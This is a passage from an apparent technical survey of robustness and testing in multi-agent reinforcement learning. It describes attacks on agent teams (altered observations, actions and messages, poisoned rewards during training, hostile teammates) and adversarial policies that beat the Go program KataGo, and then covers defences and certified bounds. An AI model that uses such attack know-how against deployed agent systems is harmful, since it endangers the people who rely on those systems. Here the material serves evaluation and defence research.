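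Language-model agents have the same difficulty, although they have not trained together. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for the other, who guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. If the players have not agreed what the light means, using it earns 0 on average, so showing the animal is better. Many models still used the light, and mixed pairs scored well below 5. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine such tasks, and newer models were not consistently better.

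Cross-play results depend heavily on which partners the tester chooses. Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent based on GPT-6.1 with no training in the game. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with adaptive partners that could make every salad, but in only 33% when each partner could make only some of them. With partners that stuck to a fixed recipe, it succeeded every time in both kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that most methods do substantially worse with partners trained by a different method than with partners from another run of the same method. Tests that only change the random seed are therefore too easy.

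Rewards earned with different partners are hard to compare, because a low reward may only mean that the partner is weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, divides the team's reward by the highest reward known to be possible with that partner. An agent that earns 40 with a partner that allows at most 50 scores 80%, while one that earns 60 with a partner that allows 200 scores 30%. The maximum is usually estimated by training another agent with the same partner. Some of the tested agents did better than these estimates, so the estimates can be too low and make an agent look better than it is.

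Tests should also include copies of the same agent if they can meet in operation. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars that got stuck at a narrow passage because each yielded to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually take the gap. A test that counted only collisions would have missed this failure.

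## Testing against attackers and faulty teammates

An attacker or a fault can interfere with what agents observe, what they do or how they learn. Developers test for this by searching for the interference that does the most harm within stated limits.

### What the attacker controls

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveyed 57 papers on attacks against trained agents and defences against those attacks. It later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The survey classifies attacks by the part of the system they exploit. The table also includes attacks during training, which the survey leaves out, and separates teammates from opponents.

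| The attacker controls | Change to the Markov game | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Agent i acts on õᵢ = oᵢ + δᵢ, where the size of δᵢ is at most ε | The agent's sensors, or the scene in front of them |
| Actions | The environment receives ãᵢ instead of the policy's choice aᵢ | The link between the policy and the machine |
| Messages | Agent i receives an altered or invented message | The network, or permission to send messages |
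| Rewards or training data | Agents learn from r̃ᵢ instead of rᵢ | The training process |
| A teammate | The attacker's policy α replaces πⱼ | One member of the team |
| An opponent | The attacker's policy α plays the other side | Permission to take part |

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the policy networks' weights. A grey-box attacker can run the networks on any input but cannot see the weights, and a black-box attacker sees only how the agents behave.

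In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams of agents trained to keep a safety cost (a numerical penalty for unsafe behaviour) below a limit. In one task, six agents jointly control simulated robot hands. The white-box attacker first looks for actions by the compromised agents that would raise the expected safety cost even if the other agents did their best to compensate. It then looks for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make them choose roughly those actions.

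For one training method, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0 to 21.4 when three agents were compromised. The task reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, so a monitor that checks only reward would miss this attack. A test with random noise of the same size would also miss it, because the noise left the safety cost at zero.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost from one attacked step. This limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents. In the robot-hand task, going from one compromised agent to three multiplied the extra cost by between 1.6 and 3.2, depending on the training method, while the limit increases ninefold.

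In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how altered actions affect teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. They trained the teams with QMIX, a common method that combines the agents' individual value estimates into a team estimate. An earlier attack that targets one agent at a time cut the average win rate on six maps from 98.7% to 69.6%.

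**Messages.** If messages are part of an agent's observation, altering them is a special case of altering observations, but a limit on the size of the change may be unrealistic. Standen and colleagues point out that people often cannot read the messages that trained agents exchange, so an attacker could replace a message completely without anyone noticing. Their survey cites an attack by Xue and colleagues as highly effective against one such form of communication. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and the same two colleagues attack the messages of a single victim and use the networks' gradients to find the most vulnerable agent, messages and time steps.

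**Rewards and training data.** *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker that alters both rewards and actions during training to steer the agents towards policies of its choice. The number of alterations needed for the attack to succeed can grow more slowly than the number of training steps. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, a million steps would require about a thousand alterations. Tests of the finished policies might not reveal such tampering, so the developer also has to protect the training process.

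**A teammate or an opponent.** If the other agents' policies are fixed, they act as part of a stationary environment, so an attacker that controls agent j faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It can train its policy α with any standard learning algorithm, using the negative of the team's reward. A policy trained this way is called an adversarial policy, and it harms other agents only through its behaviour in the shared environment. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) uses this approach to train a hostile teammate. The attacker cannot choose which agent it controls or alter what the others observe, and it needs the full state and the reward only while it trains in simulation.

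Standen and colleagues judged attacks through ordinary behaviour to be the most feasible kind but also the least effective. The Go experiments described below are strong evidence against their judgement about effectiveness.

### Why one disturbed agent can bring down a team

In the doorway example, suppose robot A has learned to go and robot B to wait. An attacker alters B's observation so that B's policy treats the doorway as an open corridor. B goes, A goes as usual, and they collide. The attacker did not tamper with A, but A's policy is safe only as long as B waits.

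Larger teams have many such dependencies. Agents take positions that make sense only if a teammate covers them, or start tasks that need several agents. If one agent acts strangely, the others soon face situations that were rare in training, and their responses can make the problem worse.

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin et al., 2020) was an early demonstration that attacking one agent can defeat a whole team. The attacker first learned which wrong actions by that agent would hurt the team most, then altered the agent's observations to make it take those actions. The team's win rate in a StarCraft battle fell from 98.9% to 0%.

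The Wolfpack attack also targets the teammates who would normally help. It has three steps:

1. Pick one agent i at random and replace its action with the one that has the lowest estimated value for the team, ãᵢ = argmin Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where Q is the team's own value estimate.
2. Calculate how this loss would shift each teammate's preferences among its actions, and select the teammates with the largest shifts.
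3. Replace those teammates' actions in the same way for the next three steps.

Wolfpack uses a separate model to predict when an attack will do the most damage. It cut the average win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. In battles with eight marines, the win rate fell from 97.6% to 11.4%, although the attacker could interfere at only four steps per battle and replace at most ten actions. Part of Wolfpack's advantage over the earlier attack, which targets only one agent at a time, may come from altering more actions. Wolfpack also requires strong access, since the attacker must overwrite actions and use the team's value estimates.

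*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the interactions between agents. The attacker divides the team into two groups and estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much one group's behaviour reveals about the other's. It then blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that reveal the most about the other group, and replaces some actions with ones that reveal little about it. In StarCraft, the replacement action is often to retreat.

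The table shows the percentage of battles won by teams trained with QMIX that had no defence. In the last column, one randomly chosen unit is missing, as if it had broken down.

| Team | No attack | One agent at a time | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96.0 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 stalkers | 99.2 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 97.6 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
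| 8 marines | 92.8 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 9 mixed units | 98.8 | 83.8 | 52.7 | 18.8 | 80.8 |
| 10 mixed units | 98.6 | 65.6 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 |

The interaction-breaking attack lowers the average win rate from 97% to 6%, while Wolfpack lowers it to 40%. These figures don't show which attack is stronger for the same amount of interference, because the two attackers have different budgets. On the three maps with the smallest teams, the interaction-breaking attacker replaces an attacked agent's action at every step, while Wolfpack can act only in short bursts.

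The damage extends beyond these maps. When ten agents had to collect food together on a grid, the interaction-breaking attack lowered their success rate from 97% to 56%. In a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark with random teams and starting positions, the win rate for one type of army fell from 60.9% to 10.9%.

A missing unit weakens a team and disrupts its coordination. Results on the eight-marine map roughly separate the two effects. A team trained against interaction-breaking attacks won 87% of its battles with one marine missing, so seven marines can usually win. Most of the ordinary team's drop to 13.3% must therefore come from what its agents had learned. With three marines, even the specially trained team won only 25%, so lost strength probably explains much more of the drop.

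### How a weak Go player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Search is measured in "visits", and a few thousand visits per move are more than enough for superhuman play.

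Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023, first released in 2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Each attacker played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with older versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. It had grey-box access to KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies when searching ahead.

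The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could not affect the result, and trained a new attacker against this version.

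The new attacker exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the group. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move. Against the unmodified version, it won 97% at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

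Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It wins because KataGo makes serious blunders in positions that few other opponents would create. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, again with grey-box attackers.

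The first defence was to train KataGo on dangerous positions. From December 2022, its developer started up to a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%, but it rose back to 92% after the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. This extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence. Another attacker learned a new method, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

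In the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but it still lost often to the last attacker and to a new one trained separately.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
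| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The gift attacker needed 6% as much computation as the system it beat, the last attacker of the arms race 26%, and the separately trained attacker less than 5%. The arms race gave partial protection, because the resulting program was harder to beat when it searched more.

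The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Cyclic attacks beat this program too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

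The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they cannot show whether later versions still have the weakness. They show that a defence can completely stop a known attack but leave a closely related one almost as effective. The StarCraft results are similar. Teams that Lee, Kang and colleagues trained against Wolfpack won 92% of battles under that attack, but only 14% under the interaction-breaking attack.

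### A procedure for attack tests

The following procedure avoids the main weaknesses of these earlier tests:

1. **State the attacker's access and budget.** The statement should cover what the attacker can alter, how many agents it can reach, how large each change may be and at how many steps. It should also give the attacker's knowledge of the networks and its training budget.
2. **Choose what counts as harm.** Collisions and other safety violations need their own measure, since Zhu and colleagues' attack raised safety costs without lowering reward.
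3. **Run simple comparisons.** Random interference with the same budget shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices. Removing one agent covers an ordinary breakdown.
4. **Train a fresh attacker against every defended version.** Some attackers should continue from earlier successful ones, and others should start from scratch or from an early stage of training, since they may find a different weakness. The gift attack came from an early version of the original Go attacker.
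5. **Vary who is attacked, when and how strongly.** *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) searches for the most critical agents, where earlier methods always attacked the same ones. In a small team, a tester can try every combination: eight agents contain only 56 groups of three. Weaker interference also needs testing, because Zhu and colleagues found that larger changes to observations did not always do more damage.
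6. **Report the worst case found.** The report should include the attacker's budget and the number of failed attempts, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

The worst result needs confirmation on new episodes. Suppose a team would win 90% of its battles whichever three agents the attacker chose, and the tester runs 100 battles for each of the 56 possible groups. By chance alone, the lowest of the 56 win rates would be around 83%. Retesting the lowest-scoring group on new battles removes this bias.

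Real attackers often lack white-box access, but allowing it in a test makes weaknesses easier to find. A developer can then check whether an attacker with less access could exploit them. Relying on secrecy is risky because an attack can work on systems it was never trained against, as Wang and colleagues' attack did on other superhuman Go programs.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists within the stated budget. A failed one may only mean that the attacker did not find it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

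E(π) = max J(α, π) − v,

where J(α, π) is the attacker's expected result, v is the result it would get if both sides played perfectly, and the maximum is over all possible attackers α. Any particular attacker gives a lower bound on E(π). If perfect play would win half the games, an attacker that wins 72% proves that the exploitability is at least 22 percentage points. An attacker that wins 5% proves nothing, because a better one may exist. Researchers can calculate the maximum exactly in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

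The arms race shows that an attacker's failure can make a system look more robust than it is. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. The last attacker then beat all of these versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

More test games against the same attacker would not solve this problem. The rule of three would give an upper bound on that attacker's win rate, but the bound would not apply to a different attacker, because adversaries choose their strategies deliberately rather than at random. To rule out every attack within a budget, a developer needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers all of them. The next section explains certificates and training for robustness.

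## Training for robustness and proving bounds on it

Robustness training exposes agents to disturbances while they learn, so that fewer failures remain. A certificate proves a limit on how much harm any disturbance of a stated kind and size can do. Both depend on which disturbances the developer chooses.

### The worst case over a chosen set

Ordinary training looks for the joint policy π with the highest expected return J(π). Robust training looks for the policy with the best worst case,

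max min J(π, u),

where the maximum is over joint policies and the minimum over all disturbances u in a set U. The set can contain sensor errors, different versions of the environment or faults in a teammate.

The doorway example, where robot A earns 1 − 5q on average by going if robot B goes with probability q, shows how much A's choice depends on U. If U contains every q up to 0.1, A should go, and its average reward is at least 0.5. If U contains every q up to 0.3, going could earn −0.5 on average, so A should wait and earn 0. If B never goes, A misses a reward of 1 per meeting by using the larger set. But the smaller set doesn't protect A if B always goes, in which case A would lose 4 per meeting.

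In a robust Markov game, the environment's transition probabilities are uncertain. Each agent has its own uncertainty set and tries to maximise its worst-case return over that set, as *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) defines it. A commonly used set contains every distribution that can be reached from the estimated one by shifting at most a share ρ of the probability. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so that its average value is 9. With ρ = 0.05, the worst case shifts 5% of the probability to the worse state, and the value falls to 8.5. If the model also contains a state worth −100, the worst case shifts the 5% there instead, even if the action could never lead to that state, and the value falls to 3.5.

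Most of this research also uses "rectangular" sets, in which the worst case can differ for each state and joint action. This lets an algorithm work backwards one step at a time, but it can exaggerate the danger. For example, a rectangular set allows a floor to be slippery only where the robot needs to turn, even though a wet floor is slippery everywhere.

A robust Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can raise its worst-case return by changing only its own policy. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) uses this definition for systems judged by their long-run average reward. Such an equilibrium protects against a wrong model of the environment but not against a faulty teammate, because it assumes that the other agents keep to their policies.

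Robust equilibria are also hard to find. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two opponents who are uncertain only about rewards, which means that nobody knows a fast general method. Researchers therefore often settle for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each agent and no agent can improve its worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. In the doorway example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which robot goes.

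Earlier guarantees for learning such an equilibrium with these sets required a number of samples that grew with the number of joint actions, and therefore exponentially with the number of agents. Wang's algorithm, from November 2026, needs a number that depends only on the largest number of actions any single agent has, but halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 16 instead of 4. For agents with five actions each, 100 steps, ρ = 0.1 and a permitted error of 1 in a return of up to 100, the new bound falls below the earlier one at about 12 agents. At that point it is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ samples for every state, so the method is still far from practical use.

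### Minimax training against the other agents

M3DDPG, an algorithm from 2019, applies the worst-case idea to the actions of the other agents. When agent i estimates the value of the next state s′, the algorithm uses

min Q(s′, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ + δ),

where the minimum is over all changes δ to the others' actions up to a small limit. The agent thus learns to prefer actions that still work if everyone else acts slightly badly at the same moment.

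This set fits real faults poorly, because usually one agent fails badly while the rest work normally. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that a single hostile unit easily misled StarCraft teams trained with M3DDPG or with MADDPG, the standard algorithm that M3DDPG modifies. In one battle, the hostile unit drew two teammates away and left the remaining teammate to face three opponents.

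Making the set larger causes a different problem in cooperative games. If a training partner's goal is to minimise the team's reward, its best strategy is often to sabotage the task. In the salad-making game from the section on coordination failures, it could keep its ingredient and never hand it over. The other cook would then get no reward whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this by requiring every policy to be the best response to some possible partner. A cook that insists on one recipe is allowed, because a partner might be making the same salad. A cook that never helps is excluded, because that is not the best response to any partner. The method therefore suits preparing agents for unfamiliar but competent partners, and deliberately leaves out saboteurs.

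### Training against a learned attacker

A team can train against a fixed attacker with any standard algorithm, just as an attacker can train against a fixed team. Lee, Kang and colleagues prove this for attackers that alter both observations and actions. They train teams against their interaction-breaking attack as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, pick a random group of up to K agents, which may be at most half the team.
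2. Run the episode with the attacker blanking out observations and sometimes replacing the group's actions.
3. Update the team's policies, then update the attacker's estimates of how strongly the agents influence one another.
4. If the team succeeds often enough, make the replacement of actions more frequent.

Teams trained this way learned to cover for one another. For example, when the attack drove a medical unit away from the battle, wounded units went to it for treatment and then returned.

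The type and strength of the attack both matter. When the researchers replaced the blanking with small gradient-based changes to the same inputs, the eight-marine team's win rate with one marine missing fell by about 50 percentage points, to 38.5%. Attacking too many agents at once also made it harder for the team to learn. In a mixed team of five, the best limit was one agent at a time.

Robustness did not always reduce ordinary performance. In the newer StarCraft benchmark with random teams, these teams also did better than other robustly trained teams when nobody attacked them. The method needs extra computation to estimate how much the agents influence one another. As with the Go defences, training against one attack can leave a team open to another.

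### Making policies smooth

A smooth policy changes its output only a little when its observation changes a little. ERNIE, a method from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, rewards this directly. For each observation o, it searches for the small change δ that alters the policy's output most,

R(o) = max D(π(o + δ), π(o)),

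where D measures the difference between two outputs and δ may be no larger than ε. Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average of R, with λ setting how much smoothness counts. To keep training stable, each update of the policy also takes into account how δ would change in response.

The researchers prove that if action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the observation, then observation errors up to ε reduce the expected return by at most

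2Lε / (1 − γ)².

The bound is too loose to serve as a certificate for most systems. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −100 to 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, Lε must be no more than 0.0005, which means an observation error must not shift the action probabilities by more than 0.05 percentage points in total. Training also encourages smoothness only around the observations it samples.

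In practice, ERNIE made traffic-light controllers more robust. Bukharin and colleagues trained four controllers on a two-by-two grid and then changed the cars' speeds, the traffic flow, the road layout or the sensor noise. Ordinary controllers were sensitive to small changes, while those trained with ERNIE performed more consistently. Controllers trained with random noise coped well with random noise but poorly with different car speeds. Over ten training runs, the best results were the same for all the methods, and ERNIE mainly improved the worst ones, so it added robustness with little loss of performance.

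Smoothness is the wrong goal where a small difference should change the decision. A robot that fits through a 60-centimetre gap may get stuck in a 58-centimetre one, and a policy that responds almost identically to both gaps will make the wrong decision at one of them.

### Treating a teammate as possibly faulty

A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, and the other components do not know which one has failed. Li, Guo and colleagues model such faults in a team as a Bayesian game, in which players are unsure of one another's types. At the start of each episode, every agent i receives a type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if an attacker controls it. Each agent forms a belief about the others' types from its own history H of observations and actions.

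Earlier methods maximised the average worst-case return over the prior probabilities p(θ), which produced one compromise policy for all situations. The Bayesian method uses the updated probabilities p(θ | H) instead, so the team can cooperate fully with agents that seem reliable and guard against the one that doesn't.

Suppose a teammate has a 5% chance of being faulty. A healthy teammate covers its position 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. If the teammate fails to cover once, the probability that it is faulty rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 27%. A second, independent failure raises it to 72%.

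A deployed agent can't do this calculation exactly, because it doesn't know the others' policies. The algorithm therefore trains a belief network to predict from an agent's history which agents are under attack, and the agent's policy takes this prediction as an input. The attacker's policy learns faster than the team's, so the team always trains against an attacker that has nearly adapted to it.

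In a simple matrix game, a food-collection task and a StarCraft battle, teams trained this way did about as well under attack as teams that were told which agent was hostile. Without an attack, they matched MAPPO, the standard method this training builds on. Across a wider range of disturbances, they earned an average reward about 6% higher than other methods in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

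The method assumes a single attacker that controls the same agent for the whole episode. The proof that updated beliefs are at least as good as fixed ones also applies only in the long run, once the beliefs have become correct. If an attacker acts like a healthy teammate until the decisive moment, the other agents have no evidence for updating their beliefs before then.

### What the largest comparison found

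Most studies test a method against a few disturbances. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested three standard algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They applied 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. The observation and action disturbances affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly. They also varied 15 hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) one at a time.

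They report 82,620 experiments, the product of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 configurations and 27 evaluations. These experiments cover 3,060 trained teams, each evaluated 27 times.

The study distinguishes robustness from resilience. Robustness is the average return while a disturbance continues. Resilience is the average return when an episode begins in a state caused by a disturbance and no further disturbance follows. A power grid that keeps most homes supplied during a storm is robust, and one that restores supply quickly afterwards is resilient. Some teams had only one of these properties.

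Teams that performed better without disturbances also tended to be more robust and resilient under mild ones. This relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe, so scores measured without disturbances are least informative about robustness and resilience in the cases where safety is most at risk.

Robustness to one type of disturbance, whether to observations, actions or the environment, carried over poorly to the other types. It also carried over poorly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all of them. Li, Mao and colleagues call these forms of robustness "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations were weaker than those between similar disturbances. The evidence for this weaker correlation is strong for the three types of disturbance and more modest for the number of agents affected. As an example of poor transfer, they say the Bayesian method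 above is vulnerable to disturbed observations, but the original paper reported that it withstood them. A developer should therefore test this case separately.

Ordinary hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Letting the critic, the network that estimates values, learn faster than the policy generally helped. Having all agents share one network helped when the agents were identical but reduced performance on average. With the best settings for each task, performance without disturbances rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%.

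These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three measures they then reported. Their "early stopping" rule likewise saves the version of a team with the best combined score, so the saved version can't score worse than the final one. A developer who tunes a system this way should set aside some disturbances for the final test.

### Certificates from added noise

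Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size by adding noise to its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the theorem behind it for classifiers in 2019, and *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to teams. Each agent makes 10,000 copies of its observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and takes the action the policy picks most often.

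Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of that action under noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The agent's choice cannot change as long as the attacker changes the observation by no more than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.128. If one unit of the observation stands for 10 metres, an attacker could move one reported position by up to 1.28 metres without affecting the action. R limits the Euclidean norm of the change across all inputs, so an attacker who changes 100 inputs equally can change each by only 0.0128.

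More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the policy less certain. If doubling σ to 0.2 lowers pA to 0.7 and raises pB to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.105. The noise can also lead the agent to choose worse actions when nobody is attacking it. The certificate shows only that the action stays the same, so a wrong action can also be certified.

### Certifying a whole team

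Each certificate relies on sampling and has a probability α of being wrong. With N agents, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong at each step can be as high as Nα. Over T steps there are N × T certificates. Four agents and 100 steps give 400 certificates, and if α = 0.01 and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 98%.

The simplest correction divides α by the number of certificates. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. For each agent, they calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its most frequent action has probability below one half. They multiply this p-value by the agent's importance, which is how much the team's estimated value would fall if the agent's action were replaced by its average alternative. The procedure finds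 the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the N products is at most kα/N. The k agents with the smallest products pass, and the smallest radius among them becomes the radius for that state.

This has several weaknesses. The radius does not cover agents that did not pass. A single false certificate may cause an accident, even if the expected share of false ones is low. Importance is measured in units of reward, so rescaling the rewards can change which agents pass. The adjusted numbers are also no longer true p-values.

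The simple correction reduces the certified radius only slightly. For example, if an agent picks the same action in 9,000 of 10,000 samples with σ = 0.1, dividing α by 400 reduces the radius from about 0.124 to 0.121. The correction mainly prevents certification of close decisions, whose radius would be nearly zero anyway.

To bound the team's total reward, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible episodes. If an agent passes its test, the search follows the agent's most frequent action. Otherwise, it tries the two most frequent. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified bound. The table shows results for σ = 0.1. VDN is a training method that adds up the agents' value estimates.

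| Game (agents) | Training method | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under a test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers (2) | VDN | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers (2) | QMIX | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch (4) | VDN | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch (4) | QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The last row shows that a policy can be both stable and bad. The search also grows quickly. With two undecided agents at each of 20 steps, it has about 10¹² branches before pruning. As published, the search also has a gap when agents have more than two actions. For undecided agents, the radius ensures only that the top two actions together keep a probability of at least one half. If an attack reduces them to 26% each and a third action has 48%, the agent takes the third, which the search does not cover. Requiring the top two to keep a combined probability above two thirds would close this gap.

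Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward of a single agent without certifying each action. Their attacker has a budget B for the whole episode and can adapt to what has happened so far. If the agent reaches a given reward with probability p under noise alone, it still does so under attack with a probability of at least

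Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Suppose p is 95% and the attacker changes every observation by one tenth of σ. Over 100 steps, B equals σ and the guarantee is 74%. Over 1,000 steps, B is 3.16σ and the guarantee falls to 6%. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that their certificates did not scale to full-length games of Pong.

The paper leaves multi-agent systems to future work, but the theorem makes no assumptions about how the policy works. It should therefore cover a team treated as one large agent, provided every member adds independent noise and B covers all members' observations combined. This would replace hundreds of separate certificates with one.

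### Certificates for messages

An attacker who can falsify a message has no reason to change it only slightly. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) therefore assume a limit on how many messages the attacker can change, but not on how much it can change each one. They train each agent to act on a random subset of k messages. In operation, the agent computes an action for every subset of k messages and takes the most common one.

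In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 13 pairs contain at least one of them and 15 contain neither. An action with at least 14 votes must therefore have a vote from at least one pair with no false messages. This certifies that the agent might have chosen the action from honest messages, though it may differ from the one the agent would have taken without the attack.

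For continuous actions such as steering, the agent takes the median of the suggested actions. If most subsets are clean, the median lies within the range of actions that the clean subsets suggest. Not every action in that range is safe, however. If some clean subsets suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may steer the agent straight into it.

Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages but give the agent less information. With three false messages out of eight, only 10 of the 28 pairs contain no false message, so the guarantee for the median holds only if the agent uses one message at a time. In tests with nine agents collecting food and ten managing stock, the reward was similar with one or two false messages and with no attack. Agents trained against a learned attacker did no better than undefended ones. The method depends on most messages being correct,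 so it can't help if all the senders rely on the same faulty map.

### Attacks outside the certified radius

A small-noise certificate covers only small errors in what an agent observes. If a traffic sensor freezes and reports free-flowing traffic during a jam, the error is far larger than any radius in the table above. If an attacker replaces the action after the policy has chosen it, the certificate still holds, but the machine carries out the attacker's action.

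Certificates against observation errors don't protect against hostile teammates and opponents, who can cause failures without falsifying anything. KataGo had the correct board position and still lost to the cyclic attack, so such a certificate would not have prevented any of those defeats. These certificates also don't protect against tampering during training. If an attacker has trained a team to make a dangerous move in a certain situation, smoothing may certify that the team will still make that move when its observations contain small errors.

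## How results go out of date when agents keep learning

Suppose a developer proves on Monday that a team of drones meets its collision limit. The result may no longer apply by Friday. The drones may have updated their policies. The mix of agents may have changed because the operator added two drones or another company's drones arrived. The environment may have changed, for example if the operator moved the launch pad. Each kind of change invalidates different results. Marzari and colleagues list changing environments and interaction between agents as open problems for verification.

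### How much an update can change

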